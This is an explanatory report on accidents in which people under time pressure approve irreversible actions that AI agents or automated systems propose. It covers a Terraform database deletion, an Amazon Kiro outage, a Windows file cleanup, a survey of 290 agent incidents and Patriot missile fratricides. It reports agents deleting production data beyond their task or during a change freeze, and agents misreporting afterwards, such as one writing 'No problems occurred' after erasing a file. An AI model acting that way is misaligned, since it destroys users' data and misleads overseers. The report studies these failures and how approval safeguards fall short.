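# Irreversible Actions Proposed by AI Systems and Approved by People in a Hurry

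## What the pattern is and how to tell it from similar accidents

AI systems in hospitals, military units and company computer systems now recommend specific actions, which go ahead once a person agrees. Most of these actions are routine and easy to reverse, but a few destroy data, move money or send out something nobody can call back. A person who approves one of those in a hurry can cause a result nobody wanted. This kind of accident is easy to confuse with others that need different remedies.

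In an invented example, an online shop stops taking orders at 2:40 in the morning. Its database has run out of disk space, and the engineer on call cannot add more because the company has reached the storage limit on its cloud account. She has an AI agent connected to the account. It reads the logs, lists the company's storage volumes and tells her that the volume "orders-archive-2" is an unused leftover, and that deleting it will free enough space to bring the shop back. It asks her to allow or refuse the deletion. The shop is losing sales by the minute and her manager keeps asking for news. She reads the message once and clicks "allow". Four minutes later the shop is running. In the morning the accounts department discovers that the volume held the only copy of three years of refund records. The engineer never meant to lose company data, and the agent had written instructions never to delete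 customer records.

### The terms

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending messages, as well as answering in text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model writes a request to use a tool. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. One session can include hundreds of these rounds. The harness can also pause and ask the user before it executes a request. The action the user has to judge is a proposal, and the message asking for permission is an approval prompt. The engineer's case also concerns production, the live system that users, customers or patients depend on, as opposed to a test environment, where a mistake does little harm.

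People are under time pressure when they have limited time to decide or when delay causes losses. The engineer has no deadline but is under time pressure because every minute costs sales. Time pressure is sustained when it lasts through many decisions over hours or days, as in a long outage.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers in aviation described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead a person to miss a problem because the system gave no warning of it (an omission error) or to follow a wrong recommendation (a commission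 error). The engineer made a commission error. Automation bias is a fair description of what happened if the word "orders" in the volume's name gave her a moment's doubt and she dropped that doubt because the agent had called the volume unused.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its coding agent, uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people pay less attention to approval prompts after seeing many of them. A bias towards trusting the system can lead to the same click, but fatigue requires no such trust. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, illustrates the difference with two hospital scenes. In one, a nurse dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex because weeks of false alarms have left her with too little trust in the system. In the other, a novice trusts the system too much and delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because it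 flagged nothing. With approval prompts, the tired reflex is usually to click "allow", because that lets the work continue.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the means and time available. Irreversibility therefore depends as much on the circumstances as on the command. If the company had kept a backup of "orders-archive-2" and checked that it could be restored, the same click would have taken an afternoon to undo. Some cases fall between that and a total loss, such as when the backup is a month old or takes two days to load while the accounts department waits.

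*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. A backup meets only the first condition. If the engineer has to wake the one colleague who can open the backup store, the second fails, and recovery has to wait for that colleague. More storage doesn't help with the third, which depends on who else the action has reached.

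Restoring a backup can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's change after somebody else had worked on the same data. Restoring the saved copy of a file erased the later edits. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. They ran these tests on small synthetic files, so the results show that the problem is real but don't show how often it occurs.

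A message sent or a secret disclosed fails the third condition immediately. The company should still delete the post or cancel the leaked password, but neither step undoes the disclosure to people who have already read the secret. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences rather than by whether a command ran. For example, reverting a file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool's operation does not remove data that somebody has already copied.

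Sometimes a second action can compensate for the first, offsetting it without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, and treats deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as beyond repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. What counts as prohibitive will differ between a bank and a shop with ten employees, so the same action can be irreversible for one and not for the other.

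Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to recover and 31% were easy to recover. People probably write in public about a lost disk more readily than about a near miss, so the 40% likely overestimates the share for all such accidents. The 29% is the more useful number here, because labelling cases only "reversible" or "irreversible" would hide the ones that are recoverable with substantial effort.

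Sorting actions in advance is difficult. Sufi re-rated a sample of tools that he and Waghmare had already placed in their five classes. Of his 148 new ratings, 75 matched the old ones and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. An AI system suggested most of the new ratings and he approved them in batches, so the numbers don't measure accuracy. The reasons for the differences are more informative, and include different assumptions about whether outsiders would have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery.

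Waghmare and Sufi stress that severity is separate from reversibility. A typo in a mass email can't be undone but hardly matters. Losing access to a ward's medication records for an hour could kill a patient, even if the records are fully restored.

### A five-part test

An accident belongs to the pattern when all of the following hold:

1. The AI system proposed the action.
2. It presented the action as right, without stating serious doubt.
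3. A person with the power to refuse accepted it.
4. Time pressure shortened the review.
5. The result was one that neither the person's aims nor the system's instructions would have endorsed.

Public records of AI incidents do not sort cases this way. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure, none of which is defined by whether a person approved the harmful step. Their high-autonomy category includes people who approved an agent's proposal as well as people who only handed over a task or watched. They also note that incident reports rarely document approval requirements consistently. Anyone who applies the test to a news story will often have to leave the third and fourth parts unanswered.

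For the first part, the proposer is whoever first named the specific action and its target. Anthropic describes a user who asked its agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine, and issued a command to delete them. The user wanted a cleanup, but the agent chose those branches, so if a prompt had asked the user to approve the command, it would have been the agent's proposal.

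The second part depends on the words on the screen. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes does not count as doubt about this deletion. If the message to the engineer had included "could not check whether other copies exist", the second part would fail, because she would have seen a specific warning. Bare commands are less clear, because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, approval prompts show the command but not its effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such a prompt doesn't include a statement that the command is right, but asking to run a command amounts to recommending it, so it is reasonable to count these prompts.

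The person needs the authority to refuse and a way of refusing that stops the action, though she may not use that power well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, partly because the user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the system. The engineer, for example, was the only check on the deletion and also the person who most wanted the space.

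The fourth part, that the approver was in a hurry, is the hardest to prove. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another, with three hours left to deliver, would read nothing and test the result afterwards. These self-reports establish that hurried approval happens. For a single accident, better evidence is how long the prompt stood open, how long the same person takes on a calm day, and whether she skipped a check she normally makes. An engineer who approves a prompt without thought on a quiet afternoon because it is her ninetieth that day has approval fatigue without time pressure. Her accident falls outside the pattern, and giving her more time would not have prevented it.

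The fifth part can be judged without knowing the system's intentions. The test compares a plain description of the effect, such as "delete the only copy of three years of refund records", with what people had written or plainly intended before the accident. On the person's side, this includes the task she was working on, her messages and the ordinary duties of her job. On the system's side, it includes the instructions from the company that runs it and the requests the user typed. The fifth part holds if a competent reader would say that neither side covers the effect. Wang and colleagues defined their kinds of failure in a similar way, relying on observable evidence in the source reports and leaving out inferred intentions and mental states.

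Technical permission for an action does not show that the user asked for it. The agent's account must have had the right to delete volumes, because the deletion succeeded. Several people whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had seen agents stay inside their permitted workspace and still do more than the user had asked.

The cause of the bad proposal does not change the answer either. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may exceed what the user authorised while pursuing the user's goal. It may misjudge how far the effects reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. Whoever repairs the system has to find out which of these happened, but the test gives the same result in all four cases because the refund records were outside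 both the engineer's aims and the agent's instructions.

The case would clearly fail the fifth part if the company had instructed the agent to propose deleting every volume that no server had used for ninety days, with no exceptions. The proposal would then have followed the instructions, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote them. The effect to compare is the one a proper check would have revealed at the time, not the result of later events. If the engineer had confirmed that a second copy existed, and a fire destroyed that copy an hour later, the loss would be bad luck and wouldn't fit the pattern.

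### Four similar accidents

Sometimes the system acts without asking. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. This case lacks the third part of the pattern because nobody accepted a proposal. Tighter limits on what the agent could access would have helped, but a clearer approval prompt would not have, because no prompt appeared. A required approval step can also be bypassed, as when an agent inherits an engineer's access rights and can use them to avoid the second signature.

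In other cases the person had switched approvals off. This is common. Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval among the causes in 80 of their 290 reports, compared with 31 for an uninformative prompt. The person chose to allow a whole class of future actions before any of them existed, so she never had a specific proposal to refuse. Some prompts offer a halfway option, "yes, and don't ask again". Of the actions that run under that permission, only the one on the screen when she grants it can meet the test. Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the switching off to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Approval fatigue therefore also causes accidents in which no approval appears, so a count of harmful approvals alone will understate its effect.

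The person may also have ordered the action unprompted. If the engineer types "delete orders-archive-2" and the agent complies, the accident lacks the first part of the pattern, even if she has to confirm the deletion, because she is only repeating her own decision. Zhong and colleagues left such cases out of their study. The case is mixed if the engineer asks whether she can safely delete that volume and the agent says it is unused. She named the target, so on a strict reading the accident falls outside the pattern. But she acted on the agent's assurance, and the remedy is the same as for the pattern, which is to look at what the volume holds.

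Finally, the person may have understood the risk and taken it. An engineer who knows that the volume might be the only copy, but judges that a night without sales would cost the company more, has made a decision, even if it turns out badly. Taking that risk was among her aims, so the fifth part fails. This is hard to establish after the damage, since she has a reason to say that she did not know and her employer may have a reason to say that she did. The best evidence is something she wrote before approving the action, such as a note to her manager that the old refund records might be lost. A long history of approvals is not a substitute. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a settled preference, and a person who did not read a prompt cannot have accepted the risk in it.

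## Cases from software operations

None of the best-known accidents in software operations clearly meets all five parts of the test. The closest is the loss of an online course platform's database in February 2026. The platform's owner read the agent's proposal, agreed with it and let it run, but nothing in his accounts of the incident suggests that he was short of time. In most of the other cases, either nobody approved the destructive step or nobody outside the company knows whether anyone did.

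### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its platform stored students' homework, projects and leaderboard scores in a cloud database on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev managed the database, servers and network with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file and compares the description with that file when the user wants to make a change. The command "terraform plan" lists the differences, "terraform apply" makes the changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything recorded in the state file.

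Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he started moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS at about ten o'clock on the evening of 26 February. He was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which advised him to keep the two projects apart. He put them in the same Terraform setup anyway, which saved him perhaps five to ten dollars a month. As a result, a command meant for the new website could also affect the course platform.

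He had also recently changed computers. He assumed that the state file was in online storage, but it was still on the old machine. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course platform and planned to build all of it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled expecting five or six new resources (Terraform's word for servers, networks and the like) and seeing about a hundred. The agent was already creating them, because he had started it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He stopped it, asked why there were so many, and learned that Terraform was running as if no resources existed yet.

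By then Grigorev's account held duplicates alongside the real servers. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While the agent was deleting, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, from the other computer. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the production state file had replaced the new one.

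The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion with the AWS CLI, the command-line tool it had been using, and would run "terraform destroy" instead. It wrote that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. When he then checked the course platform, it was down. The command had deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

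The agent's argument was sound about the duplicates. If the state file had still listed only those, "terraform destroy" would have removed nothing else. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, a report for Fortune, traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which is only part of the explanation. The missing state file caused the duplicates, but "terraform destroy" deleted the real platform because the file had been restored, in the wrong folder, just before the command ran, and the command deletes whatever the file lists.

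### What Grigorev accepted

Three parts of the test are easy to establish from his accounts: the agent chose the command, it gave a reason and expressed no doubt, and the result was one he had explicitly ruled out. He is the only source for all of this, but he teaches Terraform, so the story embarrasses him and he has little reason to invent it.

Whether Grigorev accepted the proposal depends on what counts as accepting. In his written account, the agent announced what it would do and he "didn't stop the agent". In the interview, the agent asked, "how about I just run terraform destroy?", and he thought, "Let's nuke it." He does not click or type anything in either version. Rootly summarises this as a command "he approved", while Grigorev says in the interview that he saw it and didn't stop it.

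There may have been no approval prompt. Terraform normally requires the user to type "yes" before it destroys anything, but its auto-approve option skips that prompt, and Grigorev refers to an "auto-approve command" in his timeline. Claude Code has its own prompts, which Grigorev had switched off for the earlier step. He doesn't say whether he had switched them back on.

He still seems to have accepted the proposal. It was specific, he read it and agreed with the reasoning, and he could have stopped the agent, as he had earlier that evening. But he accepted by letting the agent proceed. Better wording on the approval prompt would not have been a remedy if the setup never showed him one.

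The evidence for time pressure is much weaker. No outage preceded the deletion, and Grigorev mentions no deadline. He was moving a website for his own project and could have stopped for the night. He does say that deleting the resources one by one seemed pointless, which is impatience, and he may have been tired, since it was about eleven at night. He blames the accident on relying too much on the agent, never fully testing his backups, and being overconfident in his Terraform skills. By his account, the accident is a better example of automation bias than of haste.

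His earlier intervention supports that reading. When the agent began to build about a hundred resources, he stopped it within moments because the number was absurd, so he was able and willing to review its actions. He describes no list of resources for the destroy command, only a convincing sentence of reasoning.

### How the data came back

At first the deletion did not worry him much, because AWS backed up the database every night at two. Then he found that the backups were gone too. The request to delete the database had also covered its snapshots, the copies of the database that AWS stores. The event log showed that the latest snapshot had existed, but he could not open it.

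His support plan did not let him file a technical request, so around midnight he paid for a better one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he could not see from his account, and an internal team made it available the following night, about 24 hours after the deletion. The snapshot included all 1,943,200 rows of a table of students' answers.

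Grigorev misjudged the damage twice. He believed he had backups when he didn't, and he later feared that the records of older courses were gone for good when AWS still held them. He couldn't reverse the deletion himself, so it failed one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, that whoever is responsible can restore the earlier state without another person's help. He got his data back because AWS had kept a copy he didn't know about, which an approver can't plan on.

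Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting the agent execute commands. It may draft a plan, which he reads, but he runs every destructive command himself. He also set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup into a fresh database and checks that it can be read.

### The stopped Node processes

In a smaller accident, a developer working on a remote machine approved an agent's proposal to stop all Node processes and lost access to the machine. Node is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A developer who approves such a command may be thinking of one faulty program, but the command also stops every other tool that runs on Node. These include the part of some code editors that runs on the remote machine and keeps the connection open. Stopping that part is the most likely reason he lost access.

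In this case a person accepted a specific proposal and clearly did not intend to lock himself out. To place the case in the pattern, we would also need to know how the agent worded its proposal and whether he was in a hurry. The harm was probably mild. Someone who can restart a remote machine from the hosting company's control panel usually gets back in within minutes, losing only what the stopped programs had not saved. Someone without that access might have to wait for a colleague who has it.

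The command also differs from the one Grigorev let through, because its wording shows what it would affect. What "terraform destroy" would delete depended on a file he wasn't looking at. "All Node processes" is accurate, and a reader who asked what else on the machine used Node could have seen the problem.

### The outage linked to Kiro

For 13 hours in mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a service for analyzing their AWS spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*) that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

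Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands. It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

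Neither side has published anything that settles whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon's spokesperson told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks for authorisation before taking any. Either an engineer saw a request to delete the environment and allowed it, or somebody had configured the agent to act without asking. The case fits the pattern only if an engineer allowed the request. Otherwise, it belongs with the accidents in which a person has switched approvals off.

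The press account tends to support the second. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". But this is a single anonymous source describing two outages at once, and "without intervention" could also describe an engineer who clicked through every prompt. Amazon's explanation about permissions doesn't help determine which happened, because it explains only why the system executed a delete command.

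The newspaper's sources said that the engineers had not needed another person's approval, as they normally would, because the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule also covers access by an agent.

The evidence on the other parts of the test is no stronger. Nobody has published what the agent told the engineers or what its instructions were. The word "issue" suggests a fault that somebody wanted fixed, but no source mentions urgency. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which put pressure on them to use such tools but not on this decision. Presumably nobody wanted a 13-hour outage. It is doubtful that the action was irreversible, since the service came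 back and neither account mentions lost data.

Much of the public argument was about whether this was a user error or an AI error. The distinction hardly matters for the test, because whenever a person approves a bad proposal, both the person and the AI have made a mistake. Amazon and the newspaper's sources could both be right, Amazon about the access controls and the sources about what the agent chose to do.

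### Deletions without a recorded approval

Several often-discussed cases of agents destroying data are useful mainly as contrasts, because nobody was asked to approve the deletions. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. He reported that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company.

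An approval prompt might have done little to prevent a deletion in September 2026. TechRadar's *I broke something* retells a Reddit post by a developer who had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went well. The last required clearing out an old test folder, which contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 live files and about 7,300 that were meant to be deleted. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

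Neither story mentions an approval. If the agent had asked, "Delete the old test folder?", a careful person would probably have said yes, because deleting it was part of the job. The instructions clearly ruled out the result, so the case meets that part of the test. Everything known about the case comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The agent told the developer at once that it had broken something, which was a useful warning, but an agent's written account of its mistake is weak evidence of why it acted.

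Recovery looked unlikely because the cleanup had also destroyed the file contents stored by Git, the system the project used to keep earlier versions of its files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Commenters recommended recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but neither story reports that any files were recovered. The loss would have been minor if there had been a copy on another computer.

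In October 2026 a Swedish television series lost a finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats a claim by anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server and the agent deleted the edited episodes of The Challenge, along with several hundred days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to a technical breakdown. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors are recutting the season and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

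TV4 has kept the details private, so this case can't be tested until more comes out. Before the investigation, TV4's programme director said that no AI agent had acted independently. Taken literally, that could describe a person approving an agent's proposal, or equally someone deleting the wrong folder by hand while the company used AI for other work. It would be a mistake to count the lost season as an AI accident based on anonymous sources whom the broadcaster contradicts.

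### The survey of 290 public reports

Individual stories show how such accidents happen, but the best evidence of which causes recur is the collection of 290 reports by Zhong and colleagues. They found 205 in GitHub issues, the public bug reports on the site where many programmers share code. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws. The reports concern 13 products, most often Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers removed duplicate reports of the same event.

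They labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. This is a sensible way to get through so much text, but many of the counts started from an AI's labels of people's complaints, so small differences between them mean little.

Only 158 of the 290 are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The survey's best-known figures use different totals. The 40% of cases classed as unrecoverable is a share of the incidents and exploits whose outcome is known, so it includes both real losses and losses that someone showed to be possible. Everything was lost in 23% of cases and part was lost in 17%, such as the work since the last saved version.

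The figures on causes cover all 290 reports, including weaknesses. A report can have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Those 105 include the 80 cases of automatic approval and the 31 of uninformative prompts, which add up to 111, so at least six reports involve both.

One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

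Uninformative approval prompts are closer to the pattern this report describes. In an example from the survey, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex then asks the user to approve a small program that checks that the file exists, edits it, and searches it for the new word. A user in a hurry will not work out what each part of the program does before approving it.

Even a very short command can mislead. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because a tilde on the command line stands for that directory unless it is quoted or escaped. To catch the mistake, an approver would have had to know this rule and remember it while reviewing the command.

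The 31 can't be read as a count of harmful approvals. Some may be weaknesses that never harmed anyone, and some harmful approvals may be missing, because the survey has no category for a person who received a perfectly clear prompt and clicked "allow" because the site was down. Its two headings for the user's part are automatic approval and uninformative approval, and neither covers haste. Zhong and colleagues, who also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, were mainly interested in what users can see and control and weren't trying to measure time pressure.

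In 50 reports, the model understood the task but went too far. In one of them, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A proposal like this is hard to catch because it starts from something the user did ask for. The agent's report afterwards is also a poor safeguard. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

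Among users whose awareness is known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% had not noticed it when security researchers described the case, typically because the harm was a silent theft of passwords or keys. These figures surely overstate how often users notice harm, since people don't report losses they haven't noticed.

### Why public reports cannot give a rate

Public reports can't show how often an approval ends in disaster, which anyone deciding whether to give agents access to production systems would want to know. The reports provide an unreliable count of the disasters and no count of the times people approved similar actions, because nearly all of those approvals pass without incident and go unreported.

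Counts of reported disasters can be misleading without the number of approvals. If two agents each had 30 reported disasters, but users had approved 30,000 deletions by one and 30 million by the other, the first would go wrong once in a thousand approvals and the second once in a million. Their public records would look the same. The survey's 97 reports on Claude Code and 28 on GitHub Copilot therefore don't show that one is more dangerous than the other. The gap could come from the number of users, the kind of work they do, or where they complain. Seven in ten reports came from GitHub issues, so a product whose users complain elsewhere will look safer than it is.

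The count of accidents is unreliable too. Companies see accidents that the public doesn't, and they influence how those accidents are described. After a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026, internal documents named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Nolan, citing CNBC, writes that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the documents were written for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. An outsider can't tell whether somebody removed an embarrassing truth or corrected a mistake. The television season shows the opposite risk, that a count based on headlines includes accidents an agent may have had nothing to do with.

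Near misses become public even less often. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own system. It might have passed a quick review, and in production it would have taken down the database. The company never rolled it out, so there was no accident to report, and the case became public only because a journalist asked.

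The most serious gap is the lack of rejected proposals. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve, so calculating it also requires the number they rejected. A collection of accidents leaves those out, because a rejected proposal doesn't cause an accident. The public accounts could look much the same whether reviewers caught 99 of every 100 harmful proposals or only 10.

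A company that runs agents could calculate both rates if it records every proposal with the decision and the outcome. It would also have to judge which of the refused proposals would have done harm. Researchers can find these rates faster by planting harmful proposals among ordinary ones and counting how many are approved.

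## Cases from air defence, military targeting and medicine

Soldiers were approving automated proposals under time pressure decades before AI agents existed. After some of the resulting deaths, official investigators could question the crews and examine recorded data, so the facts are better established than in most software cases. The case that most closely matches the pattern occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet.

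### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them, for instance as aircraft or as a particular kind of missile. This automation is rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote the criteria for each class, whereas a trained model would have derived them from examples. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army over several decades, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

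At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery fired, and its missile hit the Tornado, killing both men on board.

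The computer had applied its criteria correctly. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The accident was still outside the purpose of the system's instructions, even though the computer had followed every line of them. The Patriot crew's rules allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but the Tornado was an aircraft. The criteria were meant to recognise such missiles and did so poorly.

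It is less clear how the crew accepted the proposal. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. But Hawley says batteries later took a precaution so that the system "could remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests automatic mode was already in use. If this battery was using it, the crew may have accepted by not intervening, as Grigorev did when he let his agent run "terraform destroy".

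### What the crew could have known

The control station lacked most of the evidence that would have saved the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed.

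That equipment can use several codes. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although the Tornado might not have answered that query either if its equipment had no power.

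The crew could have weighed the lack of a reply differently. An enemy missile does not answer, but a friendly aircraft with a fault doesn't either, so silence is strong evidence of an enemy only if the identification equipment is reliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

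The crew could also have waited. The British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew did not know that, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and blamed the aircraft's identification equipment. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but found that the rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It also listed the classification criteria, training, missing communications, planned flight routes and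 misleading instructions to aircrew among the contributory factors. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because a crew that followed the same rules could repeat the mistake.

### Trust that the army had taught

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced the problem to long before that night. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and operators did not learn about it in training. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", which grew after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on rote drills.

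Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against placing much blame on the operators. The label fits the army's habits better than it fits this crew, who followed their training and had very little evidence against the computer's classification.

The army had also set up the Patriot system to operate largely automatically. The Defense Science Board judged that this would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

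If the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 friendly flights would produce about four false alarms. In a war with nine real missiles, nearly a third of the alarms would then be false. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one in 200 would be. The computer's rate of mistaking friendly flights for missiles is the same in both wars, but for a crew that fires at every alarm, each shot is far more likely to kill a friendly crew in the war with fewer missiles.

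These numbers are invented, but the real record was also bad. Two of 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. That figure excludes any false alarms that crews recognised in time.

### The F/A-18 and the extra approval step

The other friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, was lost after commanders had added a safeguard. After the Tornado accident, batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement.

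Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false target, but its seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

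This accident meets most of the five-part test, but nobody knowingly accepted a proposal to fire. The director gave an order he understood as preparation, and he either did not know or did not remember that it would start the engagement. The extra step therefore gave him no chance to reconsider. An approval step can protect people only if the person taking it knows what it will trigger.

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so a launch is not fully irreversible for the first few moments. An army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not ended the engagement in that time. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation attributed the accident to operators at two Patriot batteries. The findings took more than 20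 months to appear.

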